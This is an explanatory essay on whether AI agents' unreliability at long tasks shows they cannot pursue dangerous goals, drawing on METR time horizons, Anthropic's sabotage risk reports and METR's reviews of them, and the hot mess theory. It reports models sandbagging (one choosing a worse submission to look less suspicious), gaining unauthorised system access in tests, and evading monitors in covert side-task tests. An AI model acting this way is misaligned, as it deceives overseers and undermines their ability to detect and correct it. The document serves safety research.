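# Limits on long tasks as evidence that AI cannot pursue dangerous goals

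## The argument and the terms it uses

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. At each step, the model reads the results so far and takes an action, such as editing a file or running a command, until it finishes the task or stops. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) compared skilled people and AI agents on the same software and research tasks, and found that the longer a task took the people, the less often the agents completed it.

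Some developers and safety researchers take reassurance from this. A model that loses its way in a long programming project, they reason, would also lose its way in a long plan to do harm, so a current model could not carry out such a plan even if it had one. Risk reports on the most capable models use versions of this argument. It has a simple form:

1. To cause a catastrophe in pursuit of a goal, a model would have to carry out a long chain of steps, each depending on earlier ones, and do so reliably and mostly unnoticed.
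2. The model cannot sustain chains of that kind.
3. So the model cannot pursue such a goal effectively.

Premise 1 describes the kind of disaster that worries people who study misalignment, the possibility that an AI system pursues a goal its makers did not intend. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) observes that the usual scenario assumes both a wrong goal and systems that "remain coherent optimizers over a long horizon", meaning that their actions keep pushing toward one outcome for as long as the plan lasts. In one route to catastrophe described in *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), AI systems earn money on the internet, copy themselves onto new machines and accumulate resources until they hold destructive power. An agent on that path has to pay for computers, keep its copies running and recover when somebody shuts an account, and a mistake in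 the second week can undo the first week's work.

Whether Premise 2 is true depends on the model and the date, and it can be measured. Premise 1 is a claim about the world, which no test of a model can establish. Someone can therefore accept every evaluation result and still reject the conclusion by describing a catastrophe that takes few steps or that can still happen after many failed attempts.

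The conclusion is only about ability. "This model cannot pursue a dangerous goal effectively" and "this model has no dangerous goal" are separate claims, and either can be true without the other. Evidence for the first comes from testing what the model can do when it tries, while evidence for the second comes from observing what it tries to do across many situations. The first may also stop being true sooner, since a model's successor may well be more capable and inherit its aims, if it has any.

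### Where it stands among safety arguments

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Developers in several British industries have to write them. Clymer and colleagues adapted the idea to AI. In their version, the developer argues that the chance of catastrophe during a period of use is below some threshold, such as 0.1%. They sort the arguments a developer could use into four kinds, and explain them by asking how one might show that a robber will not steal a diamond.

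There are four kinds of argument that a diamond is safe from a robber. An inability argument applies if the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet, and it holds whether or not anyone guards the diamond. A control argument applies if the robber is a capable adult in jail, where restrictions prevent the theft. A trustworthiness argument applies if the robber is free and able to steal but firmly committed to obeying the law. A deference argument applies if the owner hires a security service and takes the manager's word that the diamond is safe. In the AI version of deference, a credible AI adviser vouches for other systems. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the four in this order as their systems grow stronger.

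The argument from long tasks is an inability argument, though the words "mostly unnoticed" in premise 1 complicate this. If a clumsy agent would fail only because the developer's monitoring would catch it, the argument depends on the monitoring and is a control argument. It is an inability argument only if the agent would still fail with the monitoring switched off.

Clymer and colleagues require that the AI systems be incapable of causing unacceptable outcomes "in any realistic setting", which includes unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. To show this, a developer first needs a red team, people who play the attacker, to list the strategies that could lead to disaster. Instead of testing real attacks, the red team designs proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins chosen so that a system unable to do them could not carry out the real attack. The system must fail these tasks even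 after the developer has fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on examples of people doing them. The developer must also argue that this training brings out whatever ability the system has, that the system will stay incapable while people use and modify it, and that the red team is about as inventive as the attackers it imitates.

The fine-tuning guards against sandbagging, which is when a system deliberately performs below its ability on a test. A poor score shows inability only if the model was trying, and a model with a dangerous goal might have a reason not to try.

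The argument from long tasks uses a suite of long software problems as the proxy. If every catastrophic plan is long, then failure on long tasks rules out all such plans at once, including ones the red team never thought of, which narrower tests cannot do. Clymer and colleagues similarly propose tests of planning ability as evidence that AI systems will not devise strategies the red team missed. However, long software problems are less closely connected to the threat than narrower tests are, because debugging a program differs in many ways from evading a security team, for example.

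Scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools, memory, checks and further instances of itself, cause a further difficulty. A better scaffold can raise performance with no change to the model, and a red team will probably not find the best one for a given task. Clymer and colleagues therefore ask for a margin of safety, meaning that the model should fail at versions of the task well below the dangerous level. They rate tests of dangerous capabilities as strong in practicality and potentially strong as evidence, but weak in scalability. A system able to automate half of cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous abilities, such as supporting itself online.

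### Three meanings of coherence

Writers on this subject use "coherence" for at least three properties, and a good deal of the disagreement comes from sliding between them.

Premise 2 is about long-horizon coherence, which means keeping a plan going over many dependent steps without losing track, contradicting earlier work or giving up. An agent that rebuilds a company's billing system over several hundred steps has this coherence, even if it works just as hard for a rival in its next session.

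That agent lacks goal consistency, the pursuit of the same aim across separate interactions and situations. A chatbot can have goal consistency even if it is poor at sustaining long tasks. For example, it might nudge every customer toward the same brand of shoes but lose track of any job longer than ten minutes.

Error incoherence is a statistical quantity, the share of a model's error that comes from variation between repeated attempts and not from a constant mistake. Hägele and colleagues measure it by giving a fixed model the same question many times, usually at least thirty, and splitting the error in two:

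$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. The score for a set of questions is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors. A model that picks the same wrong option every time scores 0, and a model whose mistakes all come from scatter scores 1.

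Hägele and colleagues score the individual checks in a coding benchmark by counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, then taking the squared distance from 1. On a pass-or-fail task scored this way, an agent that passes with probability *p* has an average error of 1 − *p* and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), so its error incoherence is *p*. If the task is long, an agent that succeeds on nineteen attempts in twenty has a great deal of long-horizon coherence, yet its error incoherence is 0.95. An agent that fails all twenty has shown no such coherence, and its error incoherence is zero. Because error incoherence describes the character of whatever errors remain, a high value does not mean that a model is weak, and it cannot stand in for premise 2.

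### The time horizon

The usual evidence for premise 2 is the time horizon, a measure that the nonprofit evaluation organisation METR introduced in a 2025 paper by Kwa and colleagues. An AI agent's 50% horizon is the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time, where length means how long a skilled human needs for the task. The 80% horizon is the same measure for an 80% success rate.

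METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people. For the original paper, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks. The shortest take seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Repairing the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies, aiming for a thirtyfold speedup. Professionals with about five years' experience on average made more than 800 timed attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, or an estimate by researchers where no usable human time exists. METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, and METR (2026) reports that 31 of them take eight hours or more, of which only five have measured human times.

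These hours measure how long a task takes someone new to it. In a test by Kwa and colleagues on some of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

Agents then attempt each task several times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. For every agent METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from near-certain success on very short tasks toward zero on very long ones:

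$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *t* is the human time for the task and *p* the predicted chance of success. The fit supplies two numbers for each agent, *h* and *β*. When *t* equals *h* the expression inside the brackets is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks lengthen. In a post on its modelling choices, METR (2026) gives the horizon at any other success rate *p*:

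$$\text{horizon}(p) = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At 80% the term in brackets is one quarter.

Take Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR puts its 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a summary of METR's data file, lists an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Those two readings imply a slope of roughly 0.6, and the rest of the curve follows: about 91% success on a fifteen-minute task, 66% on a four-hour task and 40% on one of twenty-four hours. (Horizons have since risen. Metavert lists about 17 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, and in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that such abilities were also becoming harder to measure.)

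Two features of this curve matter for premise 2. First, success becomes rarer as tasks get longer but never drops off suddenly, so "cannot" is a strong word for what the curve describes. For a month of work (167 hours), the formula still gives a success rate of about 17%, though this is an extrapolation, since METR's suite had no task over 30 hours. The second feature supports the argument, because premise 1 asks for reliability and the horizon is drastically shorter at high success rates. The same formula puts the 99% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at around twenty seconds. That number should not be taken literally, because measuring a real 99% horizon would require some 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, with almost no faulty ones, as METR (2026) explains in a note on the limits of the method. But a model's time horizon always depends on the success rate chosen, so anyone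 who uses it in a safety argument has to say which rate the dangerous plan would need.

The horizon is also read off a fitted curve, so it can seem inconsistent with the raw results. In an example from *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on nearly 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes. It had failed every attempt at tasks of two to four hours, and a single smooth curve had to fit both results. The 50% is also an average across tasks, and the model's chance of success on each one can be much higher or lower. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks near that length, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

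The formula also assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time, so that each tenfold increase in length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the data for 26 AIs. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes and was close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR also leaves failed human attempts out of its averages of human time, and ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including them raises horizons by 28 to 47%. Even with uncertainties of this size, AIs generally succeed less often on longer tasks, but it is unwise to base a safety threshold on whether a model scores ten hours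 or fourteen.

The hours in a time horizon measure how difficult a task is by how long it would take a person. The most common misreading is that an agent with a twelve-hour horizon can work alone for twelve hours. An agent usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would, and an agent that runs all weekend may still have a short horizon.

A task is long in this sense only if its parts also depend on one another. METR counts solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because a thousand people could each solve one without speaking to each other. Its example of a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried. According to Premise 1, catastrophic plans have the same kind of dependence. A fraud made up of ten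 thousand unrelated phone calls would not, so it would count as a short task by this measure, however long it took to make them all.

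## The case that unreliability on long tasks keeps today's models safe

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made versions of this argument in four risk reports between October 2025 and August 2026. Its models improved greatly over that period, and with each report it claimed less about what they could not do. METR reviewed three of the four reports and saw material that Anthropic withheld from the public versions.

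### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, came out on 28 October 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe it as practice for reports that Anthropic's safety policy might later require. It assesses Claude Opus 4 as of summer 2025. Anthropic (2025) defines sabotage risk as the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model that writes code inside an AI company could hide a flaw for a future model to exploit, or spoil safety research. The definition leaves out harm that people deliberately cause with a model.

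Much of the case rests on three claims. Claim 1 is that Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need "more than tens of minutes of autonomous action". Claim 2 is that the model cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when a prompt tells it to. Claim 3 is that it probably has no dangerous goals that persist from one interaction to the next. Claims 1 and 2 are about ability and Claim 3 is about goals, and Anthropic gives separate evidence for each. (The minutes in Claim 1 are minutes of action by the agent, so they do not convert directly into a time horizon, which counts human time.)

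For Claim 1, Anthropic drew on published test results and its staff's informal use of the model. Opus 4 often made clear errors on longer tasks, even in small software projects, where the company had worked hardest to bring out its abilities. Some errors were very basic, such as getting two- and three-digit sums wrong, calling functions that did not exist in common programming libraries, and trying to receive payments at made-up account numbers. The last error would matter to an AI system trying to survive on the internet by earning money, a route to catastrophe that Clymer and colleagues describe.

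METR agreed with Claim 1 but not with all the evidence for it. Anthropic had counted the model's vulnerability to jailbreaks and prompt injection, which trick a model into ignoring its rules or its user, as a sign of low reliability. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) replied that being easy to trick is almost no evidence of how well a model handles complex work.

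They also thought that a very expensive scaffold might get Opus 4 to do hour-long software tasks reliably, for instance by sampling a thousand answers and taking the most common one. This did not worry them much, because such a scaffold would be impractical and a model that could reliably do hour-long software tasks would probably still be far too weak to pose a sabotage risk. Claude Opus 4.6 later had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, so by February 2026 a Claude model was doing hour-long software tasks about four times in five without such an expensive scaffold.

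### Why clumsy sabotage would come to light

Unreliability is weak protection if a model can keep trying, because an agent that fails nine times in ten will succeed sooner or later. But Anthropic expected that if Opus 4 attempted something as difficult as sabotaging an experiment or running a model without permission, the model would "fail visibly often enough for us to notice" a general tendency toward sabotage. In many cases staff would also notice repeated failures along one route and could add safeguards there.

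Unreliability handicaps a saboteur more than a test score suggests, because a saboteur that has to stay hidden cannot work by trial and error, as agents do in ordinary programming. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, says that a handful of unambiguous attempts could be enough for the company to remove a model from important work, modify it heavily or monitor it much more closely. The saboteur therefore needs a success rate far above 50%, and time horizons are much shorter at such rates.

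A small calculation shows what the inference depends on. Suppose each attempt gives the model away with probability *q*, and that attempts are independent of one another. After *n* attempts, the chance that somebody has noticed at least one is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If *q* is one in five, the chance of noticing at least one of ten attempts is 89%. But *q* is a product of several probabilities: the attempt has to fail, the failure has to look like sabotage rather than an honest mistake, and someone has to review it. Suppose, for illustration, that half of attempts fail, half of those failures look deliberate, and reviewers see one session in ten. Then *q* is 0.025, the chance of noticing anything after ten attempts is 22%, and it takes about 91 attempts to reach 90%. Successful sabotage can leave traces too, which would raise *q*. The inference is therefore weak unless the model tries often.

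An unreliable model is more likely to fail at elaborate sabotage, but its frequent honest mistakes also make it harder to tell whether a poor piece of work was sabotage. Anthropic describes an exercise in which an automated auditor examined versions of an older Claude model that had been prompted to behave strangely. The auditor identified the behaviour in seven of ten cases. One of the three it missed was a model that quietly did research badly, which Anthropic says could be mistaken for an ordinary lack of ability.

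Developers can miss incidents even when they search for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four times Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty setup had connected them to the real internet. One incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed it, and staff found it in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR.

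The model was working on a task it had been given, so the incident is not evidence of a hidden goal. But nobody noticed it for about seven months, although the transcript was in the company's own records, and Anthropic wrote its February report on Opus 4.6 without knowing about it. However, Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents again, but no others as serious. A company can therefore find this sort of failure afterwards if it looks hard enough, but this helps only if the harm can still be reversed.

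Anthropic did not regard its general claims as sufficient on their own, because they gave strong reassurance about sabotage that requires long, reliable and hidden execution but less about one-off actions. The pilot report therefore also examines nine specific pathways to catastrophe, and for each it considers the model's abilities, its goals, the chance of detection and any factors specific to that pathway. Anthropic felt least able to rule out a model leaking company secrets to damage the company, though this pathway was also the furthest removed from direct catastrophic harm. The company warned that its overall conclusion depended on several supports together, and that risk could rise substantially if any one became much weaker.

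### From tens of minutes to week-long projects

In February 2026, Anthropic said that Opus 4.6 could do many kinds of work that would take a human specialist hours, although it did not always succeed. Anthropic had previously said that its best model became unreliable after tens of minutes. The claim about ability also moved from first place to fourth. Claim 4 is now that the model has limits on reasoning without visible text and on carrying out "complex long-term plans", and that together these limits make ambitious harmful actions very difficult given Anthropic's security and monitoring.

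Because Claim 4 mentions security and monitoring, it is partly a control argument. It concerns what Opus 4.6 could do while people and other models were watching, whereas the pilot's Claim 1 concerned what Opus 4 could do whether or not anyone was watching. Anthropic says that limits on ability usually support its case indirectly, by giving it confidence that a simple monitoring measure would be enough. It relies more on these limits for pathways that are harder to execute. Where harm could come from many small, easy acts, such as slightly careless safety research, it relies mainly on evidence that the model is not inclined to do them.

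Anthropic also uses unreliability as part of its evidence for Claim 3 of this report, that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous coherent goals from Anthropic's tests. It notes that the model sometimes got date arithmetic wrong, ignored available tools and deleted files by accident. Anthropic reasons that a model that makes such mistakes would probably also slip up while hiding a goal across large numbers of tests and monitored conversations. It saw no slips of this kind, so it concludes that the model probably has no such goal.

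A model's unreliability on long tasks can legitimately count as evidence about its goals, but mainly against a goal that it would have to conceal nearly everywhere. It is much weaker evidence against context-dependent misalignment, in which a dangerous aim appears only in some situations, because most of the time the model has nothing to conceal. Accidentally deleting a file is also a different kind of failure from revealing a secret. Anthropic calls the evidence "indirect but non-negligible".

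METR was uncertain about this claim. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) pointed to misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR suspected that the model could often tell when it was being tested, and thought it plausible that other misbehaviour of similar severity remained undiscovered.

The evidence that Opus 4.6 could not manage long plans was also thinner than the pilot's evidence about Opus 4. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests of research ability, so those tests could no longer show a limit. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. It asked whether better scaffolds and tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, and reported that none thought so. Their estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30% to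 700%, with a median of 100%, or a doubling.

The staff named some persistent weaknesses in Opus 4.6. It could not manage a week-long task with the usual ambiguity by itself, and it did not understand the organisation's priorities well enough to make trade-offs. It also had trouble revising its approach in response to new information and keeping track of context in large codebases. Most of these weaknesses matter for long plans, since a plan that runs for weeks will meet surprises. But the survey was about replacing a researcher, which is a broader job than sabotage. A model could lack a junior researcher's judgement and still be good enough at the particular skills a harmful plan needs.

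One result suggested greater capability. On a test that involves speeding up low-level code, Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with a new scaffold, more than twice what it managed in the standard setup. Anthropic had equated a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of expert human work. It took the result as a sign that existing tools, more than the model itself, were limiting performance to some extent. The company described its case that the model was below the relevant capability threshold as "more tenuous than for any previous model" and said that near-future models would very probably cross that threshold.

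METR agreed with Claim 4 and agreed that the overall risk was very low, but one of its two main objections was to this evidence. It thought that a small staff survey would not reliably catch dangerous new abilities, and that the figure of 0 out of 16 somewhat overstated the result. Of the 16 respondents, three had at first said that a drop-in replacement was likely within three months, and two had said that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, and METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them.

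METR also wanted predictions that could turn out to be false. Anthropic had not said which long tasks Opus 4.6 would fail at, so no result could clearly contradict its claim. In an earlier version of its review, METR listed Anthropic's failure to specify which abilities sabotage requires as a significant problem. METR removed that item after Anthropic revised its report, but it kept its complaint about the lack of predictions and said that tests that could set an upper limit on current models' abilities were still feasible. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra makes a broader complaint in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), saying that AI companies do not make the kind of structured claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify.

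The reviewers added that they were more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This evidence comes from experience and does not depend on any particular account of what the model cannot do, but it does rely on people knowing about the incidents that happen. The January break-in took place during testing, so it does not contradict what METR wrote, but nobody knew about it in March.

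### From what a model can do to what it can hide

In its April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* on Mythos Preview, Anthropic accepts that the model may be able to perform every task in the report's six risk pathways if it has enough computing power, no monitoring and the chance to fail and try again. The company therefore generally stops relying on limits to the model's capability to argue that it is safe, except for limits on its covert action and reliability.

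This is no longer an inability argument in Clymer and colleagues' sense, because Anthropic does not claim that Mythos Preview would fail on an unmonitored server. Premise 2 was that the model cannot sustain long chains of dependent steps. What remains is the narrower claim that the model probably cannot complete such a chain without being noticed and without practice runs. Mythos Preview may well be able to finish a long job if it can fail at it several times first. The pilot's inference about visible failure still holds, and the case now depends on it much more.

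Besides testing how well Mythos Preview reasons without showing it, Anthropic tested more directly than before whether the model could keep a secret and choose the right moment to act. In a test called SHADE-Arena, a model receives an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and must complete both without a monitor noticing the harmful one. Earlier models almost never managed this while writing out long reasoning, and Mythos Preview did so about 3.8% of the time. When the prompt told it to act only if it was confident of success, it attempted only one of the side tasks and completed it undetected about 35% of the time. On a second test of the same kind, that prompt lowered its success rate.

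Mythos Preview was also bad at keeping a password secret over a long conversation in which another AI tried to extract it. It could not reliably take an action at a very low, chosen frequency unless it was given a source of randomness. That ability would help a saboteur avoid being caught by occasional checks.

Results like these are better evidence for the "fail visibly" inference than a list of coding errors, because they measure whether a monitor notices harmful work. But they have weaknesses, which Anthropic lists. No test reproduced the tasks in the risk pathways. The secret was written in the model's prompt, which may make the model more likely to reveal it than a goal acquired in training. Models might therefore be better at acting covertly than the scores suggest. METR had already reported in March, from preliminary results, that recent models might sometimes evade monitoring competently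 when their visible reasoning was switched off.

None of the eight main claims about misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) mentions long tasks or complex plans. Claim 1 is that models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". The others concern whether the models have dangerous aims, whether safeguards would limit the harm, and whether Anthropic has considered the right threats. The company acknowledges, among other limitations, that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes and that relevant abilities may change suddenly as models get larger. The wording changed across the four reports as follows.

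| Report | What Anthropic said about task length | Limit on ability that it relied on | Its rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (October 2025) | Unreliable beyond tens of minutes of action | Errors on complex tasks, poor concealment | Very low |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Capable, not fully reliable, at tasks that take people hours | Long-term plans and hidden reasoning, with safeguards in place | Very low |
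| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Capable, not fully reliable, at tasks that take people hours or days | Acting covertly and reliably, without retries | Very low, but higher than before |
| Several models (August 2026) | Not part of any main claim | Covert capabilities | Low |

In a later system card, the document that accompanies a model's release, Anthropic said the change from "very low" to "low" reflected greater uncertainty after the incidents in its hacking tests. The change did not come from a new result on long tasks.

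METR's review of the misalignment section followed on 20 October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or to training that aims to make models well-behaved. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

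METR and Anthropic agree on the conclusion, but METR relies on limits to the models' abilities, while Anthropic now bases much of its case on other grounds. If METR is right about the monitoring, Anthropic's remaining argument about ability is weaker, because a model that is bad at hiding is safe only if somebody is watching closely. METR's own reason does not depend on monitoring, but it holds only while the models stay limited.

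METR soon became less sure how limited the models were. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from 5 November, covers a different danger, that AI speeds up or takes over AI research. With much fuller access to Anthropic's data, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low for the models of mid-July, but it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for that danger. Research consists of long, ambiguous projects, the kind of work that Anthropic's staff had said in February was beyond Opus 4.6, so this bears on the models' limits even though it is not a finding about sabotage.

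### Could a model fake the weakness?

All of this evidence assumes that the models were not sandbagging. If a model with a dangerous goal held back, its poor scores would reassure people when they should worry. Anthropic addresses this objection in each of the first three reports, and its answers change as the argument does.

One reply is that training tends to remove any habit of holding back. Anthropic had made great efforts to train Opus 4 to be reliable, and a model that holds back during such training loses reward. METR answered that a model could still hold back on long tasks if Anthropic had mostly trained for reliability on short ones, and the pilot report did not contain enough detail to tell. In the report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic made the reply more specific, saying it had trained the model to do well on mathematics and software tasks like those in its capability tests, so sandbagging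 on those tests was unlikely. But the same report also says, in a passage on training incentives, that Anthropic avoids training on tasks of extreme length. The reply therefore has little force for such tasks.

Anthropic also argued in the pilot that pretending to be weak would rarely help a model. Opus 4's unreliability was a major reason staff gave it fewer tasks and powers, and a saboteur would want more of both. METR disagreed, arguing that a misaligned model could prefer to wait for a more powerful successor or a better opportunity, and might meanwhile want researchers to underestimate how quickly AI was improving. I think most readers would side with METR, since Anthropic's argument assumes an impatient saboteur.

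The main reply in the pilot was that Opus 4 fitted a gradual trend, in which each model was somewhat more reliable than the last but still made many mistakes. If Opus 4's mistakes were fake, then within about one generation Claude models must have gone from real unreliability to high reliability and gained both the ability and the wish to hide it. Anthropic said it would have been somewhat more worried about sandbagging without this history of similar models.

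The reply works only while each model resembles the one before it. METR thought it plausible that Opus 4.6 differed too much from Opus 4.5 in scale and training for the older model's good behaviour to give strong assurance about the newer one. The jump in capability to Mythos Preview was larger than between earlier releases, and Anthropic gave less weight to continuity as evidence about the model's goals. Some scores also broke the trend. Anthropic was surprised that Opus 4.6 did better than the more capable Mythos Preview at keeping the password and at acting at a chosen low rate.

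Anthropic doubted that Mythos Preview had deliberately underperformed (sandbagged) on those tests. To do so convincingly, the model would have had to choose a believable level of failure and keep to it without revealing the scheme in its written reasoning. This argument is reasonable but somewhat circular, because it uses the model's limited ability to deceive as a reason to trust tests of that same ability. In one transcript from a separate test, Mythos Preview had several submissions with unfairly high scores and chose a worse one to look less suspicious. One transcript doesn't establish a strategy, but it shows that a model can hold back on a single occasion without a long plan. Anthropic remained moderately confident that sandbagging had not undermined its results, though less confident than it had been about earlier models.

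Clymer and colleagues recommend the usual remedy, which is further training on the tests. But Anthropic explains that training a model directly to get past a monitor would probably make it better at concealment. The company thinks it would learn more by training a hidden goal into a model and then watching whether the goal shows during ordinary work.

When Anthropic moved its case from long tasks to covert abilities, it adopted evidence that bears more closely on sabotage but that a misaligned model could more easily fake by sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Long coding tasks resemble what companies train models to do, and thousands of users see the failures in everyday work, so a model would have to underperform almost everywhere to fake them. Everyday use provides no such check on a test of concealment, and the test's purpose is easy to guess.

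## The case that more capable systems fail by inconsistency

Anthropic's reports treat unreliability as a weakness of particular models that shrinks as models improve. But some researchers think a system does not automatically get better at pursuing a single goal as it becomes more capable, so even very capable AI systems may keep failing in inconsistent ways that serve no particular goal. If they are right, inconsistency could still offer some protection against dangerous goals after models have become good at long tasks.

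### Doubts about single-minded machines

The standard argument that AI could cause human extinction assumes that very capable systems will pursue their goals single-mindedly. Grace (2022) questioned this assumption in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk).

Grace starts with the utility maximiser, an agent that always does whatever best promotes one fixed measure of value, given its beliefs. Such an agent has a reason to want control of almost everything, because almost any resource could help it a little. But no physical system can do the calculations needed to always choose the best action, so every real agent is at most a pseudo-agent, Grace's term for something that pushes toward an outcome without taking every chance to bring it about.

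Pseudo-agents range from thermostats to people and beyond. Grace thinks there may be many useful systems that resemble maximisers even less than people do. For example, a machine built from a huge number of reflexes, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north", might keep a house tidy. It would not search for strange new ways to tidy, and nothing in it would push it to become more single-minded.

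One reason to expect strongly goal-directed AI is that buyers want a system they can hand an objective. Grace answers that if maximisers do damage whenever their objective is slightly wrong, buyers also have a reason to choose less goal-directed systems. Employers, for example, often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways.

An agent with contradictory preferences does badly by its own standards, so it has a motive to make them consistent. Grace doubts that the attempt always works. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices a problem with oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, its preferences are still circular.

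Grace concludes that pressures toward goal-direction exist, but that nobody has measured how strong they are or how much goal-direction a disaster would need. She also concedes that people "seem enough like utility-maximizers already to be alarming". This weakens the reassurance considerably, because an AI system could be dangerous without being more single-minded than an ambitious person. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, contend that existing work already answers Grace's points, or that they no longer apply to a slightly different version of the argument for risk.

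### A survey about intelligence and coherence

In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, then a scientist at Google Brain, tried to test the link between intelligence and goal-direction by asking people about it. Fourteen acquaintances with backgrounds in neuroscience and machine learning took part. Four of them each wrote a list: one of machine-learning models, one of non-human organisms, one of well-known people and one of institutions such as companies and governments. Five people then ranked all 60 entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. (One person both wrote a list and ranked by intelligence.)

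Hägele and colleagues, who later built on the survey, reproduce its questions. The intelligence question was about an entity's capability, regardless of how effectively the entity uses it. The coherence question was phrased in several ways: how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well that behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity is "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". The starting order was random, nobody ranked both properties, and Sohl-Dickstein did not tell participants what he expected to find.

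Entities that ranked as more intelligent tended to rank as less coherent. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a LessWrong forum post reviewing the essay, describes the correlation as strong among organisms and AI models and moderate among institutions. Sohl-Dickstein inferred that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to take over the world in pursuit of one goal.

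The survey measured impressions, and the participants agreed much less about coherence than about intelligence. The wording also makes simple things seem more coherent, because a single goal easily explains the behaviour of a creature that does very little. The behaviour of a large company is hard to explain that way, even if the company is much better at getting what it wants. *Notes on the hot mess theory* adds that the sample was small and that the correlation could break down for more intelligent systems.

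*Notes on the hot mess theory* objects most strongly to the idea that catastrophe requires extreme coherence. The US Congress was among the least coherent institutions in the survey, but if it could achieve almost anything it wanted, it would still gather power and resources effectively, however badly its members got on. The review also quotes Lauro Langosco, who suggests asking how much influence a system has on its environment instead of how coherent it is.

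Sohl-Dickstein had anticipated part of this when he suggested that a system's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction that it applies coherently. Suppose total capability rises from 10 to 100 while the coherent fraction falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Effective capability then rises fivefold, from 8 to 40. So even if the survey's findings about coherence were right, they could not show whether more intelligent systems are less dangerous.

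He also thought that incoherence would at least be obvious at every stage of development, whereas a coherent system with the wrong goal might seem cooperative until it turned on people. This resembles Anthropic's expectation that a clumsy saboteur would fail visibly. The reviewer was sceptical, partly because a very clever and coherent system could pretend to be less coherent.

### Splitting the errors of language models

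Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, used measurements instead of impressions. Their measure, error incoherence, is the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias. Two hypothetical models illustrate how it works.

| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error incoherence |
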